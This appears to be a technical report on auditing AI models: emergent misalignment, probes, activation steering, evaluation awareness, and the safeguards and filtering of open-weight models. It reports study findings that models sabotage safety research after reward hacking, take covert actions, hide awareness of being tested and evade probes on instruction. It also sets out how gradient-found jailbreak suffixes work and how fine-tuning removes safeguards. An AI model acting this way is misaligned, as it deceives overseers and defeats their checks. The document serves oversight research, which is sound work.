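Another comparison suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model showed almost no misalignment, even though the code had the same flaws. The model trained without that explanation seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write such code. In a further version, the training data contained insecure code only when a certain trigger was present, and the model gave misaligned answers almost only with that trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

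In follow-up work, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with training data containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. In a larger model, a much smaller change than in the earlier work, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, was enough to produce it. The financial data resemble the advisory firm's business. If the firm trained its assistant on transcripts in which advisers had pushed a fraudulent product, the assistant might also behave badly on matters unrelated to that product.

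A few bad transcripts are much less likely to cause this broad misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested mixtures of good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters depending on the subject. It also found misalignment after reinforcement training that rewarded wrong answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why misbehaviour spreads. To train a model to give bad advice in only one field, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training settled on general misbehaviour, which was the more efficient and stable solution.

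One proposed remedy is for the customer to remove bad examples before training. Others are to mix in good examples or penalise drift on unrelated prompts during training, or to train the model again afterwards. In the OpenAI study, retraining on only 120 examples of secure code brought one model's misalignment rate back to zero, but the researchers knew what had gone wrong and which questions would reveal it.

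Rewards with loopholes create a related risk. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. When the researchers later had it work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. This fits the security-class result, since in both cases the training no longer implied that the assistant was acting against the user's wishes. A customer who writes a scoring rule should therefore read some of the highest-scoring replies to see how the model earned its scores.

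### The developer's checks

A developer can check the training data for prohibited content, test the finished model and filter its replies once it is in use. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning describes automated tests of each finished model for 13 categories of harm, and the company can block a model that fails. Researchers have nevertheless got harmful fine-tuning past such checks.

Even a working check enforces the developer's rules rather than the customer's. For example, a model that recommends unapproved funds could pass all 13 categories. The customer also may not learn which test questions the developer used, so a pass is little help in judging how the model would respond to the customer's users.

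### Which models customers can still fine-tune

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed the models open to fine-tuning in November 2025. The table compares that list with availability in early December 2026 and adds two companies the institute did not cover.

| Company | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano with examples; o4-mini with rewards | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only |
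| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | None |
| Google | Five Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Newer models include Gemini 3.8 Flash with examples, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite with rewards |
| Amazon | Not covered | Its own Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite with examples or rewards |
| Thinking Machines | Not covered | Its own Inkling and other companies' open-weight models |

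OpenAI is withdrawing the service in stages. It closed the service to newcomers in May, and in July it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, along with their fine-tuned versions, for removal on October 23. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last date for new jobs. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models now will be able to use the result for only a few weeks.

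Claude's brief period of public fine-tuning ended with less press coverage. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model that customers could tune, and only in one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered "Legacy" status on Bedrock on March 10, 2026, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and reached end of life on September 10. The same rule had closed the listed Llama models to new jobs by September 30. Amazon has meanwhile extended reinforcement tuning to some open-weight models.

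Google, by contrast, made supervised tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in late 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two older models that can be tuned with reinforcement learning, but only through a test version of the interface.

Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). It added its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available and markets it as easy for customers to adapt (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

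The services that give customers the most control over training mostly offer models whose weights are already public. An outside auditor who wants to fine-tune one of the strongest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, needs a private arrangement with the developer.

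## Reading and steering a model's internal states

Someone with access to a model's activations can examine what it computes while it processes a text, and can change that computation for a single reply without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is an indirect way to find out what the original model was doing, because it produces a different model.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that works from activations. To build one, a researcher first collects two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, such as honest and deceptive answers to the same questions. The sets should be alike in every other respect, because training picks up any consistent difference. If the deceptive answers are longer, the probe may measure length instead.

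The researcher then runs the examples through the model and records the activations h at one layer, often near the middle. Training finds a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the two sets:

score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A quicker method is to average the activations of each set and use the difference between the averages as w. Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. With h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1.5, the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the probability is 0.62.

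Finally, the researcher runs the probe on ordinary traffic and sets the threshold so that the probe flags a tolerable share of that traffic, as with a text classifier.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes can detect deception from a model's internal states. The researchers trained probes on simple material, such as Llama 3.3 70B following instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, including the model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

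### Probes in production

A probe gives a score for every token, and the developer has to combine these scores into one verdict. Averaging works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score 5, while the others score −3. The average is −2.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives 5, but it also gives a long harmless prompt thousands of chances to set off a false alarm.

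In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier. The selected probe in the table scores short windows of tokens, using learned weights for the tokens in each window, and takes the highest score.

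| Error rate | Text classifier | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
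| Missed attacks, several turns | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. Another design caught all of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also helped but made training 22 times as expensive.

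The selected probe was about as accurate as the text classifier overall, and running it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much because Gemini had already computed the activations. It was weakest on attacks spread over several turns and attacks rewritten as stories. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in its Gemini products. The tests covered only users' messages, so they don't show how well the probes would judge the model's replies.

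Anthropic's production probes, which screen all exchanges before a check that uses more compute, also score replies. Cunningham and colleagues had to train them with only one label per exchange, although a harmful reply may start harmlessly. Requiring a high score at every token of a harmful exchange would teach the probe to flag harmless openings, so they averaged the scores over a sliding window and gave the most weight in training to the highest-scoring tokens. On a fixed collection of jailbreaks, the probes were about as robust as specially trained small text classifiers and used negligible compute.

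The AI company Reflection AI labelled the training data for its Iris Cyber Probe more finely. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split long agent sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and had language models label over a million of these pieces. The probe has about 350,000 weights, while Beam, the model it monitors, has 501 billion. The probe carries a running summary from one token to the next, so each score also reflects earlier tokens.

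Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3. Part of this gap probably comes from the probe's training rather than its use of activations, since Kimi K3 was a prompted general-purpose model that made each judgement in a single call.

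The text monitor raised fewer false alarms in other tests. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions rather than individual pieces. On single requests about security, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.93%. A deployer whose users mostly ask single questions might therefore prefer the text monitor if it has the extra computing power to run it.

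Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made against Beam. The share that succeeded without setting off the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The test favoured the probe because the attacker had never faced it and could not adapt to it. Even so, 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour remained possible by at least one route.

Probes still take some computing resources to run. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of Beam's four processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%. Organisations that run an open-weight model can use software such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which connects a customer's own probes to a running model and lets some probes stop a reply and others only observe.

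### How much the original activations add

Some of a probe's success may come from information that is already in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open-weight models in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors predicted whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed the model's answer.

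One monitor used the model's activations on the original conversation. Others used the same model's activations on an altered version, with the text paraphrased, combined into a single message or preceded by a new system prompt. The altered versions keep nearly all of the information but produce different activations.

Oldfield and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor with the original computations did best every time, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Rereading the text with the same model therefore recovered most of the performance on these two tasks, though the original computations could have a larger advantage in conversations where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. An auditor with only text access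 to a closed model can't use the rereading method either, because it requires that model's activations.

In the experiment, replaying the exact tokens through the model worked almost as well as using the activations from the original run. An auditor investigating an incident can therefore examine a reply long after the model wrote it, provided someone has kept the full text and the same version of the model.

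### Adding and removing a direction

A probe's weights w describe a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along such a direction can change what the model does. For a direction v of length 1, steering adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer while the model runs:

new h = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. To remove the direction completely, the software first measures how much of it h contains, then subtracts that amount:

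new h = h − (h · v) × v

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). This result has no component along v, since their dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The probe from the earlier example uses the same direction, so its score drops from 0.5 to −1.5 and its probability from 0.62 to 0.18. Later layers then use the changed activations.

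Researchers usually obtain v from contrasting examples, as they do for a probe. But a direction that predicts a property doesn't necessarily control it, because later layers may make little use of that direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the connections from an internal feature to later parts of the model predict whether steering with that feature will change behaviour.

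Choosing the strength takes trial and error. Adding 10 × v to the h above gives (8, 9), which points almost exactly along v. The part of h that carried other information is unchanged, but it now makes up about 8% of the total length instead of 45%. At that strength, a model may repeat the same word, bring up the steered topic in every reply or produce broken sentences.

Slightly excessive steering is harder to notice. The text may read well while the model makes more mistakes or forgets part of its task, which a grader could mistake for deliberate misbehaviour. To check for this, a tester can run an ordinary skills test at the same steering strength and also steer with random directions of the same length as v. If random directions have the same effect, the effect probably doesn't depend on what v represents. Increasing the strength α in small steps also helps, since a real effect should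 normally appear before the text deteriorates.

### What gradients add

An auditor can use gradients to find which words in a prompt caused a refusal, with the log-odds of refusing as the score. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token's embedding at once, and a simple estimate of each token's contribution is:

contribution = gradient · embedding

If a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.5, 0.25), its estimated contribution to the log-odds of refusing is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which makes the odds about 2.7 times as high. Gradient estimates are accurate only for small changes, and removing a word is a large change, so the auditor should check them by deleting the highest-scoring words and running the prompt again.

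Gradients also speed up the search for failures. Suppose a tester wants to find 20 tokens that, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change one of the 20, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. A single forward and backward pass estimates the effect of every change, using roughly as much computation as three runs. The tester can then run the 500 most promising changes, keep the best and repeat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known attack from 2023, works this way and typically produces near-gibberish. Kramár and colleagues included suffixes of this type among the known jailbreaks in their tests.

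A tester can also search for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. This is easier than searching for a prompt because activations can vary continuously. It is reassuring if even large changes don't cause misbehavior. If a small change does, there may still be no prompt that produces it, so the result is more a warning than a working attack.

Gradients can also help people read activations. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method, computes how the activations at a middle layer affect the model's later output and averages this over many positions in many texts. These averages form a fixed table for translating that layer's activations into words. The translation can reveal an intermediate step that the model used but did not include in its output. Some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe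 an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

### Evaluation awareness as a test case

Evaluation awareness is a good test case for these methods because a model can recognise an evaluation without saying so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor reading only the model's text would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

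Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, searched the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for signs that the model is aware of being tested. They wrote pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks whether the model knows it is being tested, with the answer "yes" in one exchange and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the answer and used the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages as the probe's direction. They did this for six sets of examples at all 80 layers, producing 480 probes, and kept the best probe from each set.

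The probe trained on these simple pairs had an AUROC of 0.816 at distinguishing test prompts from real use. A random direction scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" scored 0.682, so part of the signal has little to do with tests. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layers using the same data they used to calculate these scores, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

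They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94.2% of those about sandbagging, 80.6% of the role-playing ones and 37.0% of the fourth set, which had shorter and more realistic prompts. However, it also reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled exam questions, so it may partly detect formatting, although a model could use the same clues to recognise a test.

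**Editing the reasoning trace.** A probe can show that a model has information about being tested, but finding out whether that information changes its behaviour requires an intervention. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to its task.

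| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

These figures, from Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), are good evidence that thinking about tests made o3 behave better, because the effect appears in both directions. But such thoughts only partly explain its behavior, since o3 still took covert actions in almost a fifth of cases when they were inserted. The two starting rates also differ, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

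This experiment requires permission to edit a trace and have the model continue from it, but not access to activations. Ordinary text access does not include that permission. The experiment also misses any awareness that the model did not write down. If o3 sometimes still recognised the test after the edit, the true effect of awareness is larger than the measured effect.

**Steering the activations.** According to Apollo Research, Anthropic suppressed the internal directions related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made these models look somewhat safer than they were. Alternatively, the same directions may also carry something useful, such as general caution, and suppressing them may have made the models careless. Comparisons with random directions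 rule out only damage that any change of that size would cause. Separating awareness from caution would take further experiments, for example on tasks that call for care but don't look like tests.

Anthropic also estimated how often Mythos Preview had awareness that it did not express in its text. It used probes built from contrasting prompts and an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words. Apollo Research gives the resulting rates as 6.5% for unexpressed awareness and 0.8% for awareness expressed in the text. At these rates, a monitor that read only the text would have missed most cases.

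**Turning activations into sentences.** *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trains one kind of verbaliser, starting with two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

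Unlike a probe, this method does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the method's descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Apollo Research reports that in another Anthropic analysis, 16% of the descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested, although the model never expressed it.

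However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description that names the wrong detail can still help the second copy rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed with it.

By late 2026, models' awareness of being tested had become much more common in at least some tests. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This rate isn't comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because the tests and the measures were different. But such a high rate makes it hard for auditors to compare runs with and without suspicion, because only about 40 out of 1,000 runs would be free of it. If the model misbehaved in four of those 40, the estimated misbehavior rate of 10%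 would have a standard error of almost five percentage points.

The 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Steering avoids both problems because the tester can run the same 1,000 tasks with and without the awareness direction. A more realistic test would also help, but 96% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### Working on a model that someone else runs

Outsiders can do much of this on open-weight models without keeping a copy of the weights. Nguyen and colleagues rented a processor for about 40 hours to run their experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, hosts large open-weight models so that researchers don't need to rent a processor. Researchers write their experiments with a software library called nnsight. To steer a model, they specify the prompt, the layer, the change to the activations and the values to return.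 The library sends these instructions to NDIF's servers, which run the model, make the change and send back the requested values.

Some tools require no programming. Anyone can use the interactive demonstration of Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved lens on the website Neuronpedia to see which words the lens reads from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic has also released trained verbalisers for popular open-weight models.

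Results from open-weight models help develop a method, but they don't show what a closed model such as Mythos 5.2 represents internally. A direction found in Llama has no meaning in Claude, because each model arranges its activations differently. An evaluator has to find the direction again in each model, which requires access to that model's activations.

Apollo Research asks developers to give evaluators intermediate activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. It also asks for steerable endpoints, which are versions of the developer's interface that let evaluators turn down a model's awareness of being tested. If a developer has used such steering in its own tests, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access.

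A developer could offer a steerable endpoint while revealing very little about the model. It could find the direction itself, keep it on its own servers and let the evaluator set only α. The evaluator would send the same tasks at several values of α and compare the replies. This would be enough to repeat Anthropic's experiment on new tests, but the evaluator would have to trust that the direction represents awareness of being tested. To check this, the evaluator would need random directions of the same length, a skills test at each value of α and, ideally, enough access to activations to build an independent probe.

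### Why these methods are not yet a main defence

Anthropic now relies on these tools more, partly because reading a model's text has become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models' internal workings completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

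According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team's judgement carries more weight than an outsider's would, because the team has full access to the models and helped invent several of the methods.

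Models may also learn to defeat these tools. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, when prompted, could partly control their own activations and evade detection by simple probes, verbalisers and the Jacobian lens without any special training. Because the models were instructed to do this, the experiment does not show that they would do it on their own. A sensible test of any new probe is therefore to describe it to the model, instruct the model to avoid detection and measure how far the detection rate falls.

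## Holding the weights: what becomes possible and what is lost

An organisation that holds a model's weights decides for itself which activations to read and which changes to make, without needing a host's permission. It can use every method in the earlier sections and change the model in ways that hosts rarely offer.

### What possession adds

Fine-tuning services mostly accept examples, preferences or rewards. A holder of the weights can train toward any objective, including one that refers to the model's activations. Many unlearning methods need such an objective. Unlearning means training a finished model to lose one area of knowledge while it keeps the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a method called circuit breaking, which uses one collection of texts to forget and another to retain. It compares the activations of the model in training (new h)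 with those of an untouched copy (old h). In simplified form, training lowers this loss:

loss = distance(new h, old h) on texts to retain + c × similarity(new h, old h) on texts to forget

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. If old h is (2, 1) for a text to forget, training might move h to (−1, 2), which is at right angles to old h because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Later layers then no longer receive the information in the form they normally use.

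A holder can also make a change permanent. For instance, it can merge a LoRA adapter (the small matrices A and B) into the weight matrix W that the adapter adjusts:

new W = W + s × A · B

The merged model gives the same outputs as the model with its adapter, but nobody can leave the adapter off by mistake.

The weights on a holder's own disks stay the same until the holder changes them. The developer can't retire the model, reroute its requests or stop returning log-probabilities, and confidential documents can stay on the premises. A second research team can download the same file and repeat an experiment, but it usually can't repeat the model's training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

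### A deployer's own set-up

Suppose the advisory firm replaces its hosted assistant with an open-weight model of 27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 54 GB. It fits on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory and leaves 26 GB for conversations in progress. The rest of the system could look like this:

| Part | Job | Hardware | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
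| Fixed model | Writes the replies | One 80 GB processor | Infrastructure engineer |
| Probe | Scores every token | Shares the model's processor | Machine-learning engineer |
| Output classifier (8 billion weights) | Judges the replies that the probe flags | A second processor, using 16 GB for weights | Machine-learning engineer; compliance officer for the policy |
| Logs | Allow the firm to reconstruct any reply | Ordinary encrypted storage | Compliance officer |

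When the server starts, it computes a fingerprint of the weight files and does not run if the fingerprint differs from the recorded one. When a client asks a question, the probe scores each token of the reply as the model writes it. If the score crosses the threshold, the server holds back the text and sends the conversation and the draft to the classifier. If the classifier also flags them, the client receives a message saying that a human adviser will answer.

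The server logs the fingerprint, system prompt, sampling settings, tokens, both scores and the outcome. It doesn't need to store activations, because Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact tokens later recovers nearly the same information. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, activations from one layer with 5,000 numbers per token would take up 10 MB, while the text takes up a few kilobytes.

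Because these checks are part of the serving software, someone who takes over the firm's website can't skip them without also taking over the server. But the probe fits only this version of the model, so the firm has to retest it, and probably retrain it, after any fine-tuning.

A spare for each processor brings the total to four. The firm would probably also need at least two engineers who can cover for each other, and part of a compliance officer's time to write the policy, label examples and review alarms. The largest open models require much more. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they would fill 35 such processors, and conversations would need additional memory. Some companies that hold the weights and host the model for others still have commercial obligations under its licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with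 an asterisk)*.

### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban an account, correct a fault for everyone and withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over copies that other people hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

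A correction to an open model reaches a deployer's users only if the deployer installs it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many products rest on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. The advisory firm would have to hear about the flaw, test the corrected version and adapt its probe to it. Meanwhile, no developer would be watching the firm's traffic for misuse.

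Anyone else who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. They can run the model without any separate filter, and further training can undo its refusals. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues. One skilled person can share the modified model with many people who couldn't have made it themselves.

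Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations, and the model helped without objecting. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the weights released by the seven companies it listed.

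A developer can delay losing control of a model by offering it through its own service before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, adding it to its apps on October 23, 2026, and releasing the weights on November 4. Twelve days is enough time to notice obvious problems, but not much more.

### Filtering the training data

Since a developer can't intervene after release, it has to build any lasting protection into the model beforehand. The most promising method so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that it isn't in the model for later users to uncover.

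O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The first stage of their filter let through any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90% of the total. A small text classifier screened the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

They then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase.

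The result was hard to measure because always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version of the test that never showed the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

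The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' protection in place. The advisory firm could therefore fine-tune a filtered model for its own work without restoring the missing knowledge, but it would have to repeat any unlearning after fine-tuning.

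Ten thousand steps is still not many. The longest attack in the tests took two processors about 17 hours, and continuing it would have cost little more. The bigger obstacle is probably obtaining the text, since the dataset and tests the team borrowed had cost their makers over $200,000. Filtering therefore does much less to stop a well-funded group with expert help than an individual without it.

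Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using what it reads, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. A legitimate laboratory can likewise give a filtered model the papers it needs by including them in the prompt.

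Other results make data filtering look less dependable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, and conclude that it works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of its target, but 56% of the documents it removed were harmless. That paper studies training methods that confine unwanted knowledge to certain weights, which the developer can then delete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of each document. This gave a better trade-off than removing whole documents and worked better as models grew. Nobody knows whether this continues beyond 7 billion weights, because a more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from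 the few examples that slip through.

### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

Cybersecurity is a difficult subject to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

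| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points to the predecessor's score. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. One likely reason they didn't prevent more is that Moonshot AI made them after K3 had been trained. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the model probably retained whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. General training in coding may also have improved its hacking.

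The scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't show how much of the lost hacking ability further training would restore. Someone who wants a stronger open model for attacks can also use DeepSeek's. The cut achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not raising the highest score among open models, but the released model kept most of its hacking ability. Moonshot can't make a second cut in the copies that people have downloaded.

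### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly copies the model, briefly trains the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy becomes. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective.

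These methods have done poorly when people other than their inventors test them. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found that the most any defence withstood under outside attack was several hundred steps, and that defences which last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, through the same set of attacks, trying many settings for each. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one attack while keeping most of its general ability.

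Much of the difference probably arises because a method's inventors tend to test a few settings, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. Tamper-resistant training may slow down a careless user, but at present almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can still remove its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the durability of unlearning as a question without a consensus.

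### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Open models are months behind closed ones, and much of this research would matter less if the gap were years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

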